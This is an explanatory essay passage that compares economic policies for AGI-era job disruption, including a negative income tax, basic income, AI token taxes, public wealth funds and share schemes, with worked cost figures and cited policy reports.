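The fullest answer from Hassabis's side is *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), published by the DeepMind Institute. Hassabis directs the institute with Shane Legg and James Manyika (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*), though it warns readers not to treat its essays as Google's official view. *Economic Policy for AGI* evaluates eleven policies for dealing with disruption from AGI, based on whether each would protect people's welfare, preserve their agency and democratic power, be feasible, and hold up across different futures.

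A Google DeepMind research paper also called *Economic Policy for AGI* uses an automated system of several agents to compare 24 measures for disruptions ranging from shocks that call for retraining to an economy with no human labour. It recommends starting with a negative income tax, under which the government pays people who earn little, and adding targeted industrial policy. If the government guaranteed $20,000 and withdrew 50 cents for every dollar earned, someone with no job would get $20,000, someone earning $20,000 would get another $10,000, and payments would stop once earnings reached $40,000.

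This is a sensible "least regret" choice, as the paper calls it, because the government pays little unless AI destroys many jobs, and payments then rise without a new law. In American experiments between 1968 and 1982, recipients worked somewhat less, which worried politicians at the time but would matter less if machines were doing the work.

A universal basic income would pay everyone, including people who had kept well-paid jobs. Paying $20,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $5.4 trillion a year, slightly more than the federal government collected in 2025. The government could recover much of this by taxing the better-off, making the result very similar to a negative income tax. Trammell and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, treat the choice between such schemes as separate from how the state raises the money.

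Raising the money may be harder than spending it, because the United States depends heavily on taxing wages. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on AI model use, collected when a company sells access. AI companies already measure this use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. But if they sold $200 billion of AI services a year, a 10% tax would raise only about $74 for each American adult. The tax would also miss people who run open-weight models at home, and it would apply to hospitals as well as hedge funds.

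Public ownership would let people share in profits directly. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s. In 2025 its fund held about $110,000 per resident and paid each eligible resident $1,000. A national fund that paid every adult $20,000 a year from a 4% return would need $135 trillion, about twice the value of all US-listed shares. A fund could start small and grow with the AI companies, but it could not replace wages soon.

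Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reserves basic income, wealth funds and shared equity for unprecedented unemployment, and puts expanded unemployment insurance first in a milder scenario. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), a report on a survey about 79 economic policies, finds no consensus among American voters on what is needed and warns that some measures large enough for the problem will struggle to win support.

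TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* raises an objection that applies to any monthly payment from the state. Most people's bargaining power comes mainly from their work, and a government that no longer needs their labour or taxes has less reason to listen to them. The worry is serious, though not every country that lives partly on other income has stopped listening to its citizens. Norway already had a strong democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Jacobs and Imas evidently take the problem seriously, since agency is one of their tests.

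Giving people shares could protect them better than a payment that politicians can cut, but only if they keep the shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for stakes in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of buyers ended up controlling much of the country's industry. Barring owners from selling their shares for some years would reduce that danger.

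All these schemes share money within a country, so a worker in Malawi would receive nothing from an American negative income tax. Hassabis, however, said the benefits shouldn't go to just a few nations. CIGI's *The Abundance Paradox* predicts that countries with chips, data and skilled researchers will gain most, including the United States, China and India. In 2024, before the Trump administration dismantled its main aid agency, the United States gave about 0.2% of its national income in foreign aid. At that rate, the rest of the world would get about $2 of every extra $1,000 that AI earned for Americans.
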